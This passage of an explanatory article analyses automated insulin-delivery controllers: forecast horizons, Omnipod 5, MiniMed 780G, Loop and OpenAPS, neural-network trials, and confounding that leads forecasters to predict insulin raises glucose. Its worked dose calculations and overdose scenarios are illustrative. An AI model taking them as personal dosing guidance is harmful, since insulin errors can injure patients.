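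The choice of λ can matter a great deal when the horizon is short. Suppose glucose is steady at 200 mg/dL, the target is 110 and one unit eventually lowers glucose by 50. To keep the sums simple, let the controller choose a single extra dose and look only at the forecast for the end of the horizon. The cheapest dose is then

dose = 90 × a ÷ (a² + λ),

where 90 is the distance to the target and *a* is how far one unit lowers glucose by the end of the horizon. On the insulin-action curve from the first section, *a* is 8.8 mg/dL after one hour and 40.3 after four. The correct dose is 1.8 units.

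| λ | Dose, one-hour horizon | Where glucose ends up | Dose, four-hour horizon | Where glucose ends up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 units | A lethal overdose | 2.2 units | 88 mg/dL |
| 182 | 3.1 units | 47 mg/dL | 2.0 units | 100 mg/dL |
| 364 | 1.8 units | 110 mg/dL | 1.8 units | 109 mg/dL |

With no penalty on insulin, the one-hour controller doses to bring glucose all the way down within the hour. This takes more than ten units because only 18% of each unit acts in that time. The other 82% acts after the horizon ends, so the controller's calculation leaves it out. The four-hour controller accounts for about 81% of the insulin's action, so its dose is nearly right whatever the penalty.

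Even with λ set to 364, the one-hour controller gives too much insulin at the next step. At 12:05 glucose is still 200 mg/dL. The controller forecasts that the first dose will have lowered it by only 18 mg/dL at 13:05, so it gives another 1.4 units, while the four-hour controller gives 0.3. A controller with a short horizon therefore needs a separate limit on insulin on board, or some other way to account for what happens after the forecast ends.

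A long forecast can be useful even when it is inaccurate, because it includes most of what the dose will do.

### Omnipod 5

Insulet's Omnipod 5 is a commercial example of MPC with a short horizon. Every five minutes it predicts glucose for the next 60 minutes and delivers a small dose, or none, to steer glucose towards the target. The 60-minute figure comes from Royston and colleagues. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the algorithm confirms that it doses every five minutes based on current and predicted glucose, and that users can set a target between 110 and 150 mg/dL. Insulet's Omnipod site describes the prediction without giving its length, and adds a newer target of 100 mg/dL.

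The dose depends heavily on a personal baseline that Insulet calls the Adaptive Rate. The algorithm counts about half of a person's total daily insulin as background need, and it recalculates the rate each time the user changes the disposable pump, or Pod. Automatic delivery can rise to four times this rate, but the limit is lower on the first Pod, when the algorithm has no history to use.

For a user who takes 50 units a day, the Adaptive Rate is about 1 unit an hour and the maximum is about 4.2. An hour at the maximum would deliver roughly 3.1 units more than an hour at the Adaptive Rate. Insulet suggests a correction factor no higher than 1,500 divided by total daily insulin, which is 30 mg/dL per unit for this person. At that factor, the extra insulin would lower glucose by about 94 mg/dL. The limit rules out the ten-unit error above but still allows a large correction if the forecast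 stays high for an hour.

The baseline rate can also drift too low. If the user often skips meal doses, total daily insulin may fall, and the algorithm then lowers its estimate of how much background insulin the person needs, even though glucose is high.

### MiniMed's feedback control

The MiniMed 780G uses proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a method common in industrial machinery. Its basic form is

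insulin rate = P × distance above target + I × accumulated distance + D × rate of change.

The P, I and D terms have fixed weights. P responds to high glucose now, I to glucose that has stayed high, and D to glucose that is rising. The 780G adds insulin feedback, which reduces the dose according to an estimate of the insulin already in the body. This has much the same effect as subtracting insulin on board.

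*Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* describes PID as purely reactive. It is true that PID doesn't compare what different doses would do, but the third term amounts to a short forecast. Together, the first and third terms equal

P × (glucose + (D ÷ P) × rate of change − target),

which is what a controller would give if it extended the present trend in a straight line for D ÷ P minutes. If that ratio is 30 minutes, a reading of 150 mg/dL rising by 2 mg/dL a minute has the same effect as a steady reading of 210. Linear extrapolation was among the least accurate methods in *MetaboNet-Bench* at that horizon, so designers have reason to keep the weight on the trend small.

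This simpler approach has not clearly produced worse results. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* cites a comparison in which the 780G raised time in range more than four other systems did, including Control-IQ. Royston and colleagues caution that trials of different systems enrolled people with different starting points, so the controllers may explain little of the ranking. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that a closed loop needs an elaborate forecast to work well.

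### Loop and OpenAPS

Loop and OpenAPS, which users set up themselves, project glucose for several hours, long enough to include most of the effect of recent insulin and food. The core of the calculation is simple addition:

eventual glucose = current glucose − effect of insulin on board + effect of carbohydrate still to be absorbed.

Suppose glucose is 180 mg/dL, with 2 units of insulin still active and 20 g of carbohydrate still to absorb. One unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL and covers 10 g, so each gram raises glucose by 5 mg/dL. The insulin will lower glucose by 100 mg/dL and the food will raise it by the same amount, so the forecast is 180 mg/dL.

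Loop then adjusts the curve in two ways. Glucose momentum extends the latest trend for a short time. Retrospective correction compares recent forecasts with measured glucose and applies some of the difference to the next forecast, which helps when something the user didn't record is raising or lowering glucose. OpenAPS runs an algorithm called oref1, which also updates its estimate of insulin sensitivity as it runs and can respond to meals the user hasn't announced.

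A forecast built this way is easy to check by hand, but it can only be as accurate as the records it uses. If the user logged the 20 g but never ate it, glucose is actually heading for 80. A full correction from 180 to 110 would be 1.4 units, enough in theory to lower glucose from 80 to 10. In practice, the system should cut insulin as readings fall, before glucose gets that low, but how well this protects the user depends on how quickly the mistake shows up.

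### What one wrong forecast can do

With a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit and a forecast of 200 mg/dL, a full correction to 110 mg/dL would take 90 ÷ 50 = 1.8 units. Control-IQ gives 60% of that, or 1.08 units. If the forecast is right, glucose settles at 146 mg/dL.

Now suppose the forecast is wrong and glucose would really have been 130 without the dose. The 1.08 units lower it by 54 mg/dL, to 76. The full 1.8 units would have lowered it by 90, to 40, which is low enough to cause confusion or loss of consciousness. (The example is hypothetical, and assumes that the pump changes nothing else afterwards.)

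With a full correction to 110 mg/dL, glucose ends up below 70 if the forecast is more than 40 mg/dL too high, however high the forecast is. With a 60% correction, that margin grows with the forecast, from 76 mg/dL at a forecast of 200 to 116 mg/dL at a forecast of 300.

The table shows the chance that glucose ends below 70 mg/dL after a forecast of 200 mg/dL, assuming forecast errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero.

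| Standard deviation of the forecast error | After a 60% correction | After a full correction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mg/dL, about the best at 30 minutes | Under 0.1% | 2% |
| 33 mg/dL, about the best at 60 minutes | 1% | 11% |
| 47 mg/dL, as in the second section's model at four hours | 5% | 20% |

The first row is too optimistic because the forecast looks only 30 minutes ahead, while the dose acts for hours. The relevant error is the controller's error in predicting where glucose would have gone over the whole period of insulin action. The last row is closer to that error, and there one full correction dose in five would end in a low if nobody intervened. The drawback of the partial dose is that glucose stays higher for longer when the forecast is right.

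### Does replanning make up for forecast error?

The usual defence of acting on such uncertain forecasts is that the controller makes a new one every five minutes, so its noon forecast for 16:00 does not have to be right. If glucose turns out lower than expected, the next forecast starts from the lower reading and the controller reduces the insulin.

The argument is good when the doses are small. Suppose the controller spreads the 1.08 units over an hour, starting at noon, in 12 pulses of 0.09 units. If the readings show the mistake by 12:15, the pump will have delivered three pulses, which will lower glucose by about 14 mg/dL, from 130 to 116. A single dose at noon would lower it by the full 54 mg/dL.

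Random errors also tend to cancel. If a forecast is too high at one step and too low a few steps later, the controller gives slightly too much insulin and then slightly too little, and the slow action of insulin smooths out the difference.

But a controller can add insulin much faster than it can compensate for an excess. As the first section showed, it can respond to an overdose only by withholding basal insulin, which takes time to help. At a basal rate of 1 unit an hour, withholding 1.08 units takes 65 minutes, and making up for a bolus that is five units too large takes five hours.

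FDA's summary for Omnipod 5 reports that, in a 13-week study of adults with type 2 diabetes, one person requested a manual bolus that was too large for the meal. An hour after the dose, with glucose falling, the algorithm stopped insulin delivery, but the person still had a severe low and had to treat it with carbohydrate. A pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, whether the user or the algorithm chose the dose.

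The other weakness is that forecast errors often persist. Two 60-minute forecasts made five minutes apart overlap for 55 minutes, so an unexpected walk in that time makes both wrong. A wrong estimate of insulin sensitivity can last even longer.

Suppose the forecast in the example is still 70 mg/dL too high an hour later. By 13:30 the first dose will have lowered glucose by about 17 mg/dL, to 113, but the forecast is 183. That is above 180, so the controller calculates another correction. If it doesn't subtract insulin on board, the part of the first dose that will still be unused at 13:30, it gives another 0.88 units and glucose eventually falls to 32. If it does subtract it, it gives another 0.43 units, but glucose still falls to 54, the threshold for a clinically serious low.

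The same error also makes the controller too slow to reduce insulin. It should reduce basal insulin when it forecasts glucose below 112.5 mg/dL, but if every forecast is 70 mg/dL too high, it won't do so until glucose is heading below 42.5 mg/dL. Replanning helps only to the extent that new readings correct the forecast. For errors they don't correct, manufacturers rely on other protections, such as insulin caps and fallback modes.

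### Fixed equations and learned models

Most commercial closed-loop systems work mainly from equations that engineers wrote, though manufacturers and journalists often describe them as AI. Several systems update some of the numbers in those equations. Omnipod 5 recalculates its Adaptive Rate, and CamAPS FX, a phone app, adjusts its values for insulin sensitivity and the duration of insulin action and adapts to patterns at different times of day. The MiniMed 780G and Diabeloop's DBLG1 also have adaptive parts. Control-IQ, as described above, does not adapt. Royston and colleagues do not describe a neural network in any of the six commercial systems they review.

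Definitions of AI differ. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) includes adaptive algorithms but excludes fixed rules with no learning component. By that definition, CamAPS FX could count as AI, but the original Control-IQ would not. Whether a system counts as AI is less informative than which part of it learned from data and whether that part forecasts glucose, adjusts a setting or chooses the dose.

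### Neural-network controllers tested in people

The best-known trial of a neural network that chooses the dose took place at the University of Virginia, whose earlier research led to Control-IQ. To build the Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas, the researchers ran their existing MPC algorithm through about 4.5 million simulated days and trained a network to reproduce its doses, rather than training it on patients' records.

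UVA Health's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) describes a randomised crossover trial in which 15 adults with type 1 diabetes used each version of the artificial pancreas for 20 hours at a hotel. Rodrigues and colleagues give the detailed results.

| Measure | Neural network | Original MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 70 to 180 mg/dL | 86.1% | 87.3% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.9% | 1.8% |
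| Mean glucose | 130 mg/dL | 132 mg/dL |
| Time to calculate a dose | 1.4 milliseconds | 8.3 milliseconds |

Given the same inputs, the two algorithms set insulin rates that differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour. Even if every difference were in the same direction, the total would be only about 0.7 units a day. The network closely copied the original algorithm but needed about a sixth of the computing time, which matters in a small pump. The trial was too short and too small to show that the two are equally safe. A close copy also reproduces the original's mistakes, so the result does not show that a learned controller doses better.

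AIDANET, from the same university, works without meal announcements. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports a crossover trial in which six adults spent a week on AIDANET and a week on their usual care. Time in range was 66.4% with AIDANET and 63.3% with usual care, and time below 70 mg/dL was 1.6% and 0.9%, respectively. The trial was too small for either difference to mean much.

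The new network needed 11 kilobytes of storage, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version. Rodrigues and colleagues report that 99% of its small doses differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.032 units, which would change glucose by under 2 mg/dL at a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit. They also report that the doses never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. At one command every five minutes, the remaining 1% would be about three doses a day, and the size of those differences matters more for safety than the average difference.

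In a larger AIDANET study, 34 adolescents and adults used the system for five days at a supervised hotel and seven days at home, and the researchers compared the results with two weeks on the participants' usual hybrid systems. Forlenza, Moscoso-Vasquez and colleagues, in *AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop*, report that mean glucose fell from 177.9 to 163.8 mg/dL and meal boluses fell from four a day to none. Time below 70 mg/dL was no worse than with usual care, within the study's margin. This is the most encouraging result so far for a neural-network controller, because the participants had better glucose with less work. However, their glucose on usual care was fairly high, and supervision at the hotel may have helped. The study also compared whole systems, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the network.

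A 40-person trial of AIDANET with and without meal announcements was due to finish in July 2026, according to a registry entry on Tundra Space. In 2025 UVA Health said the university planned to deploy automated systems based on neural networks within a couple of years.

Another approach leaves the dosing to MPC and uses a network only to stop insulin. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a trial in which Jacobs and colleagues tested a controller that estimated exercise from a smartwatch and used an LSTM to predict lows and suspend delivery. During a 12-hour clinic session, participants spent 1.3% of the time below 70 mg/dL with this controller and 2.5% with a second exercise-aware controller, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). Both controllers used the LSTM, so the trial cannot show whether the LSTM's forecasts prevented more lows than a simpler suspension rule would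 have.

Reinforcement learning would depart further from existing controllers. The software tries doses, scores each by the glucose that follows and learns which doses score best, without an existing controller to copy. Starting this trial and error on people would be too dangerous, so developers train these systems in simulation. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* describes one that researchers tested on virtual patients who didn't announce their meals. The University of Virginia has since used the method in people, in a limited role. Tundra Space's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* lists a 16-person crossover trial, planned for February to July 2025, in which a module trained by reinforcement learning gave early bolus doses and AIDANET handled the rest.

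## Why an accurate forecaster can get the effect of insulin wrong

A controller compares forecasts for several doses, but most forecasters learn from records of people and pumps dosing as usual. A model can predict those records accurately without having learned how insulin affects glucose. Some accurate models predict that more insulin will raise glucose.

### Usual treatment and a changed dose

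An alarm needs a forecast under usual treatment, whereas dosing needs one for a changed dose. Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Lee and Shakeri (2026), in *Interventional Flow Matching*, express the difference in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In simplified form:

- P(glucose | history, dose = 2 units) describes how glucose turned out on the occasions when someone in this state took 2 units.
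- P(glucose | history, do(dose = 2 units)) describes how glucose would turn out if someone set the dose to 2 units, whatever they would normally have taken.

If the doses in the records had been chosen at random, the average glucose recorded after a given dose would equal the average glucose that giving that dose would produce. But people take more insulin when they are about to eat or when their glucose is high, and closed loops give more when glucose is high or rising.

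A hypothetical person always takes the standard dose for their food, which is one unit of insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate. Each unit eventually lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL. After four hours, 10 g of carbohydrate has raised glucose by 50 mg/dL, but one unit has lowered it by only about 40 mg/dL, because a fifth of the insulin has yet to act.

| Carbohydrate | Effect of the food | Insulin | Effect of the insulin | Change in the records |
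|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 20 g | +100 mg/dL | 2 units | −80 mg/dL | +20 mg/dL |
| 40 g | +200 mg/dL | 4 units | −160 mg/dL | +40 mg/dL |

In these records, each extra unit of insulin is associated with a 10 mg/dL rise in glucose, although each unit actually lowered glucose by 40 mg/dL. A forecaster that ignores food and adds 10 mg/dL per unit makes no errors on them. Suppose glucose is 80 mg/dL, the person has not eaten, and the controller is aiming for 110. The forecaster predicts that 3 units will raise glucose by the 30 mg/dL needed, but that dose is enough to lower it by 120 mg/dL, which is a life-threatening overdose.

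This is treatment confounding, a false association that arises because the reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome.

Recording the food does not necessarily help. If each gram of food changes glucose by f and each unit of insulin changes it by i, the records above are consistent with any values that satisfy 10f + i = 10. The true values, f = 5 and i = −40, satisfy this equation, but so do f = 1 and i = 0, which give insulin no effect, and f = 0 and i = 10, which mean that insulin raises glucose. If the dose is always proportional to the food, no amount of data can separate their effects.

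The effect of an insulin dose can be estimated from records if nothing unrecorded influences both the dose and later glucose (sequential ignorability) and if every dose of interest sometimes occurs in every situation (positivity). An unlogged snack violates ignorability, and a fixed dosing formula violates positivity because it always gives the same dose in the same situation.

Some researchers call a forecast "counterfactual" when it relies on these assumptions. Isaac, Collin and Patel (2025), in *SSM-CGM*, entered a higher planned heart rate into their model and found that forecast glucose fell by up to 5 mg/dL on average. That is an effect of heart rate only if the assumptions hold, and they did not test it by changing anyone's heart rate. (Their model had no insulin input, and nobody in the data had type 1 diabetes.)

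### Why training does not correct the mistake

A model that gets the effect of insulin wrong loses little accuracy at short horizons. Thirty minutes after a 2-unit dose, the insulin has lowered glucose by only about 6 mg/dL. If a model's typical error is 20 mg/dL, missing this effect raises that error to about 21 mg/dL, and only in the period after a dose.

Shakeri (2025), in *The Driver-Blindness Phenomenon*, proposes measuring how much a model gains from records of insulin, meals and activity by taking the error of a model that uses glucose alone and subtracting the error of the same kind of model with those records added. In the published work that Shakeri reviews, adding the records typically reduced RMSE by 5% to 10% at 30 minutes and 10% to 20% at 60 minutes. In one study of OhioT1DM, however, removing them lowered the error by about 0.3 mg/dL.

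An accurate forecaster can get the effect of insulin wrong partly because the records are unreliable. Meal times in diaries are often off by 15 to 30 minutes, and carbohydrate estimates can be off by 20% to 40%. The form of the data also contributes, because glucose arrives as a smooth series of readings, while a dose appears as a single spike whose effect lasts for hours. The same dose also affects people differently, so a model trained on everyone together may learn an average effect that doesn't fit any individual.

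Shakeri recommends that researchers routinely report the gain. A gain near zero suggests that a model ignores insulin, but a large gain doesn't show that the model has the direction of insulin's effect right. In the worked example, adding insulin records removes all of the forecaster's error because the size of the dose shows how much the person ate.

### Paired episodes with different insulin

Namazi and Shakeri directly tested whether forecasters predict the right response to a change in insulin. They cite *Learning control-ready forecasters for blood glucose management* (Rubin-Falcone, Lee and Wiens, 2024) among the work that motivates testing forecasters on changed doses as well as recorded outcomes.

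Such a test needs two outcomes for the same person at the same moment, which a simulator can supply. The team used UVA/Padova, an established simulator of type 1 diabetes, with 100 virtual adults on a simulated version of Control-IQ. They trained the forecasters on records from this group, with no experimental changes to the doses.

They then created sets of episodes for 20 virtual adults who were not in the models' training data. The episodes in each set had the same history, later meals and random variation but different insulin. In some, they stopped basal insulin or multiplied it by up to four, and in others they added a bolus of up to three times the person's average. They gave the models the new insulin plan and compared the forecasts with simulated glucose four hours after the change.

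The effect of a change in insulin is glucose with the new dose minus glucose with the original dose. Suppose simulated glucose is 180 mg/dL with the original dose and 140 mg/dL with an extra bolus, an effect of −40 mg/dL. A model forecasts 185 mg/dL with the original dose and 195 mg/dL with the extra bolus, so its predicted effect is +10 mg/dL. Its forecast for the original dose is off by 5 mg/dL, but its predicted effect is off by 50 mg/dL and in the wrong direction.

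Effect error is the RMSE of the predicted effects. Sign agreement is the share of cases in which the model gets the direction right.

| Forecaster | Basal: effect error | Basal: sign agreement | Bolus: effect error | Bolus: sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMAX (autoregressive) | 141 mg/dL | 4.7% | 26 mg/dL | 85.7% |
| GRU (recurrent network) | 87 mg/dL | 9.5% | 30 mg/dL | 76.2% |
| iTransformer | 98 mg/dL | 6.1% | 38 mg/dL | 47.8% |
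| AttenGluco | 98 mg/dL | 5.5% | 39 mg/dL | 61.7% |
| PatchMLP | 100 mg/dL | 5.9% | 31 mg/dL | 76.4% |
| PatchMLP with a glucose-specific loss | 100 mg/dL | 5.6% | 31 mg/dL | 73.4% |
| DLinear | 52 mg/dL | No response | 37 mg/dL | No response |

For basal insulin, the five deep models and the autoregressive one predicted the direction of the effect correctly only 4.7% to 9.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They also ranked the basal plans in almost the reverse order, with a rank correlation between −0.72 and −0.84. A model that simply ignored insulin would not be wrong so consistently.

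DLinear ignores insulin, so its predicted effect is always zero and its effect error is the typical size of the true effect. Every other model had a larger effect error for basal changes, so each would have done better by ignoring them. For boluses, ARIMAX, GRU and both versions of PatchMLP did better than DLinear. AttenGluco did slightly worse, although it was among the most accurate forecasters on the team's clinical-trial records.

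The simulated training records contained the false association between higher insulin delivery and higher later glucose, with a correlation of 0.45 for basal insulin and 0.46 for boluses. When the team changed the insulin themselves, the correlations were −0.93 and −0.90. The misleading slope was almost six times as steep as the true one for basal insulin but only about twice as steep for boluses, which may be why the basal predictions were worse. Control-IQ's rules fit this explanation because the system raises basal insulin when it forecasts high glucose, so a high basal rate in the records is a good sign that glucose will be high.

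Namazi and Shakeri caution that these associations do not prove the cause. The associations also do not show that any of these model designs is incapable of learning the right effect.

### Better predictions, poor choices

The team then used each model to choose from nine basal plans or fourteen bolus plans, including the original one. They picked the plan with the lowest forecast risk over four hours, on an index that penalises both low and high glucose. The simulator showed which plan actually had the lowest risk. Regret is the extra risk of using the model's choice instead of the best plan. If the best plan has a risk of 3 and the model's choice has a risk of 5, the regret is 2.

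| Method | Basal: chose the best plan | Basal: regret | Bolus: chose the best plan | Bolus: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same option every time, picked with hindsight | 47.5% | 0.79 | 47.5% | 1.15 |
| Control-IQ's original plan | 7.5% | 3.04 | 3.8% | 3.90 |
| ARIMAX | 3.8% | 4.94 | 6.3% | 3.85 |
| GRU | 6.3% | 4.68 | 8.8% | 3.06 |
| iTransformer | 7.5% | 4.59 | 11.3% | 3.66 |
| AttenGluco | 7.5% | 4.48 | 13.8% | 1.96 |
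| PatchMLP | 11.3% | 4.72 | 30.0% | 1.88 |
| PatchMLP with a glucose-specific loss | 5.0% | 4.75 | 31.3% | 1.72 |

For basal insulin, using any of the models was worse than keeping the original plan. The highest match rate, 11.3%, is about what picking one of nine plans at random would give.

For boluses, ARIMAX had the smallest effect error and the highest sign agreement, but choices based on its forecasts were hardly better than making no change. AttenGluco predicted the effects much less accurately, yet its regret was about half that of ARIMAX.

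Choosing the best dose requires knowing the size of insulin's effect and where glucose was heading, as well as the direction of the effect. Suppose glucose is heading for 190 mg/dL, the target is 110 and each unit lowers glucose by 40. The right dose is 2 units. A model that predicts only half the effect would have perfect sign agreement and rank every dose in the right order, but it would lead to a dose of 4 units, and glucose would end up at 30.

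The scoring may also have unfairly favoured models that underestimate insulin's effect, because these models tend to choose large doses. It stops at four hours, before all the insulin has acted, so it does not penalise low glucose that begins later. Namazi and Shakeri acknowledge that this may favour large doses.

To check whether extreme doses explained the poor results, the team repeated the test without the largest changes in insulin. The deep models still had bolus regrets of 1.4 to 3.0, compared with 0.84 for the best single option.

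That single option has an unfair advantage as a benchmark, because the team picked it after seeing the test results. No real controller could match the best plan in each episode, because the simulation used to find that plan includes later meals. The experiment used virtual adults and tested forecasters on their own, not a complete controller that replans every five minutes and limits its doses, so it is not evidence that Control-IQ gives people too little insulin.

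### Two equally accurate networks

Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023), in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, found that a model trained on a real person's records predicted that insulin would raise glucose. They trained two LSTMs on six weeks of data from one woman in OhioT1DM, whom they chose because she had logged her meals and doses unusually carefully. One network received the doses and carbohydrate as she had recorded them. The other received running estimates of how much insulin and carbohydrate had yet to act, which a fixed filter computed from the same records.

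On ten days of test data, the network without the filter was slightly more accurate. Its RMSE was 21.4 mg/dL at 30 minutes and 33.2 at 60, compared with 21.7 and 33.5 for the network with the filter. Both had the same temporal gain, so the usual scores gave no good reason to prefer either.

The team then applied SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method based on game theory that divides each forecast among the model's inputs. It measures how the forecast changes when one input joins different combinations of the others, and takes a weighted average of those changes. In a simple linear model, the contribution of an input is

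coefficient × (value − average value).

If the coefficient for insulin is −5 mg/dL per unit and the average dose is 1 unit, a dose of 3 units contributes −10 mg/dL to the forecast. If large doses consistently contribute positive amounts, the model associates more insulin with higher glucose.

The network without the filter had that pattern at both horizons. In the network with the filter, insulin mainly lowered the forecast and carbohydrate mainly raised it.

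To see whether this mattered for treatment, Prendin and colleagues used each network to suggest correction doses from two hours after a meal, whenever glucose was above 180 mg/dL. They tested the suggestions on five post-meal periods, using a physiological model fitted to the woman's own data. The network without the filter never suggested a dose, so median time in range stayed at 60.9%. With the filter, the median rose to 80.7% using 30-minute forecasts and 79.2% using 60-minute forecasts, and median time below 70 mg/dL stayed at zero.

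The faulty network did little harm here because the advice was available only when glucose was high. If a model predicts that insulin raises glucose, the best dose at 200 mg/dL appears to be none, but at 80 mg/dL the same mistake could lead it to recommend insulin.

Data from one person and five meals can show that the problem can occur, but not how common it is. SHAP also describes how a model uses its inputs, not what makes glucose change. Prendin and colleagues give the example of someone who often exercises around meals, whose records could make carbohydrate appear to lower glucose. Khadem and colleagues add that in time-series models, SHAP results can depend on time lags and on correlations between inputs. Changing the planned dose and comparing the forecasts is a more direct test.

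### Building in the direction of the effect

A hybrid model combines physiological equations with a part that learns from data. *Learning Insulin-Glucose Dynamics in the Wild* (Miller, Foti and Fox, 2020) keeps an existing physiological model but uses a machine-learning model to vary its behaviour over time. The hybrid still has clinically meaningful parameters, such as insulin sensitivity.

A hybrid model, which combines physiological equations with a learned part, can still get the effect of insulin or carbohydrate wrong if the learned part can override the equations. Shakeri describes experiments in which Zou and colleagues (2024) trained hybrids only to reduce forecast error. Some of the models predicted that insulin raises glucose or that carbohydrate lowers it. Many flexible models forecast well but ranked treatments no better than random guessing.

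Another option is to penalise the wrong response during training. Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues do this with flow matching, a method that produces a forecast by starting from random noise and moving it in small steps towards a plausible glucose value. They calculate how each step would change with slightly more insulin or carbohydrate. The model is penalised if insulin raises glucose, if carbohydrate lowers it, or if either effect is implausibly large or small. Zero counts as too small, so a model that ignores insulin is also penalised.

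The model was trained and tested on 100 virtual adults. The LSTM and BNODE in the table had a different penalty, for ranking treatments in the wrong order. The direction and order scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | RMSE at 30 minutes | RMSE at 60 minutes | RMSE at 120 minutes | Direction score | Order score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching, no penalty | 8.8 mg/dL | 12.7 mg/dL | 18.3 mg/dL | 0.48 | 0.002 |
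| Flow matching, full penalty | 9.1 mg/dL | 14.7 mg/dL | 24.9 mg/dL | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| LSTM | 5.0 mg/dL | 8.3 mg/dL | 13.1 mg/dL | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| BNODE (neural differential equations) | 9.6 mg/dL | 14.4 mg/dL | 20.9 mg/dL | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The penalty greatly improved the direction and order of the effects, but it raised the two-hour error by 36%. The LSTM had little more than half the error of the penalised flow-matching model and a direction score nearly as high. Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues prefer their own model partly because it responds more strongly to insulin and carbohydrate.

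A stronger response is not necessarily more accurate. Without the penalty, the flow-matching model responded about twice as strongly to insulin but scored poorly on direction. Unlike Namazi and Shakeri, the study did not compare the predicted effects with what the simulator would have produced under the same changes, so it does not show whether the effects were the right size. The forecasts end after two hours, when less than half of a dose has acted, according to the curve used earlier. The permitted range is the same for everyone, and the penalty does not guarantee a correct response in every full forecast.

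Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning*, replace the penalty with a strict rule. Their Gaussian process, a model that gives both a value and its uncertainty, predicts the next change in glucose as the sum of a straight-line relation and a flexible correction. The correction could reverse the effect of insulin in places, but the team can calculate an upper limit on its steepness. They require the straight line to fall with insulin more steeply than that limit, so more insulin always lowers the predicted change. They apply the same rule to carbohydrate, in the opposite direction.

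For meal doses, this guarantee applies to each 15-minute step. The two-hour forecast uses eight consecutive steps, each depending on the glucose predicted before it, so the guarantee does not necessarily hold for the whole forecast.

In ten virtual adults, the method kept glucose in range 90.1% of the time, compared with 85.9% for a standard bolus calculator, and did not increase lows. The calculator had the correct personal settings, but both methods received carbohydrate counts that were up to 30% wrong. The result is promising, but comparing the method with a calculator cannot show how much the constraints contributed.

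Cai and colleagues also used the past records of 40 people with type 1 diabetes and 55 with type 2 to calculate what the method would have advised. They judged the advice safe and physiologically plausible, but nobody took the suggested doses, so the effect on glucose is unknown. They designed the method for people who inject insulin, so it would need a separate test in a pump that doses every five minutes.

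### Checking the response to a larger dose

A developer can test any forecaster that accepts planned insulin by raising the planned dose in steps while keeping the history and food the same. The forecast glucose should fall with each step. The test needs to cover many situations, including low and falling glucose, because a model may respond correctly after meals but wrongly overnight.

A check that more insulin never raises the forecast is too weak, because DLinear would pass it. The size of the fall also matters. For a person with a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, one extra unit should lower the four-hour forecast by about 40 mg/dL.

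In *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026) ran a graded test of this kind on LSTMs trained on real patients' records, with a separate model for each of 13 people in a University of Manchester study and each of the 12 people in OhioT1DM. The forecasts fell as insulin rose when training penalized effects in the wrong direction, but rose with insulin when it did not. This difference was statistically significant in both groups, although the penalized model's advantage over a simpler LSTM depended on the group.

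Forecast error would have been a poor basis for choosing a model. Persistence had lower error than every network at 60 and 120 minutes, even though it cannot respond to insulin. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute this to errors building up in stepwise forecasting, so the result may not apply to direct forecasts. Their test also checks only the direction of the predicted insulin effect, because real records do not show what would have happened with another dose.

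They also describe a network by Kushner and colleagues whose weights are restricted so that insulin can only lower the forecast. Its forecasts were still reasonably accurate, with an RMSE of 28 to 43 mg/dL at horizons of one to four hours in 24 people.

No one in the three studies of the flow-matching model, the Gaussian process and the penalised LSTMs took a dose that the model had chosen, so all three methods still lack the most important test.

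### Training on varied doses

Varying the doses improves the records themselves, whereas constraints add knowledge that the records lack. In the worked example, suppose the person sometimes takes 1 or 3 units instead of 2 for 20 g of carbohydrate. Glucose then changes by +60 or −20 mg/dL, respectively, instead of +20, and only the true values, f = 5 and i = −40, fit all the records.

The models in the basal results above learned from simulated closed-loop records and still reversed the effect of insulin. This is a reason to doubt Lee and colleagues' suggestion that closed-loop records may cause fewer problems.

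In a simulator, developers can vary doses as widely as they like, and Namazi and Shakeri have released their simulated episodes. But a model trained on simulated data learns how insulin acts in the simulator, which may differ from how it acts in a particular person.

In people, the dose variations would have to be small. Suppose a study randomly raised or lowered a 4-unit meal dose by 0.4 units. If one unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL after four hours, each change would move glucose by about 16 mg/dL, while other causes might move it by 47 mg/dL, the four-hour error in the earlier example. After about 140 meals, or nearly seven weeks, a simple linear estimate of the effect of one unit would have a standard error of about 10 mg/dL, which is small enough to distinguish the true effect from zero.

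In the simulation by Lee and colleagues, random carbohydrate errors varied the meal doses, yet the LSTM still tended to get the direction of insulin's effect wrong after training on 70 days of records for each person. A neural network would probably need more data or wider variation in doses to learn the direction correctly.

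## Faulty readings, unannounced meals and people unlike the training data

A forecaster that has learned the effect of insulin correctly can still lead to a harmful dose if its inputs are wrong. The sensor may misread glucose, or the user may eat without entering the meal into the pump. Even with correct inputs, forecasts can also be wrong if the person or the device differs from those in the training data.

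### Noise, pressure, gaps and bias

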